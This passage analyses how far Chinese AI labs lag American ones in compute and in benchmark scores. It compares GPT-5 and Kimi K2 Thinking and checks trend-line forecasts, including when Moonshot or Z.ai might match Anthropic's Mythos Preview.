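A model can be much further behind in compute than in capability. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as R1 but scored slightly lower on the ECI. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison because it was trained efficiently. Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-5's compute is 16 times that of Kimi K2 Thinking. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a 16-fold difference should mean a lag of about 12 months, but K2 Thinking was only seven months behind. That would make Moonshot's training about three times as efficient, which is close to Ho's estimate of what distillation can add. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is too uncertain to rule out a smaller efficiency advantage.

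Metaculus also has a question about the size of the American lead on 1 January 2027, and prediction markets have taken bets on the best model of 2026. None of these could be settled by early December. A Chinese model would need an exceptional release in the last weeks of the year to win a market that uses a measure such as the Artificial Analysis index. The contest would be closer in a market based on Arena votes, where the gap between the two countries' models has been much smaller.

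scaling01's trend lines from July gave two incompatible pictures. On the old Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot was on course to overtake Anthropic in February 2027, and Chinese models as a group would pass American ones late that year. On the ECI, the lines never crossed. The old index no longer exists, so the first forecast can't be scored exactly. But Moonshot's best model was 18 points behind Anthropic's in December on the new index, which makes an overtaking two months later very unlikely.

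He also estimated when a Chinese lab would match Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

| Lab | Central estimate | 90% range | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 6.6 to 12.5 |

No Chinese model is known to have matched Mythos Preview by 8 December, eight months after its announcement. In July, K3 scored about 5.5 points below it on the ECI. Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M4 are newer, but their published results are on the new Artificial Analysis index, so they can't be compared directly with scaling01's estimate, which is for the ECI.

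Both ranges are therefore still open. Z.ai will probably miss its central date, because GLM-5.5 is late and GLM-5.4 scores below the best models from Moonshot and MiniMax. Counting from the April announcement understates the wait, because Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. By 8 December, the company had had a model of roughly that strength for nine and a half months.
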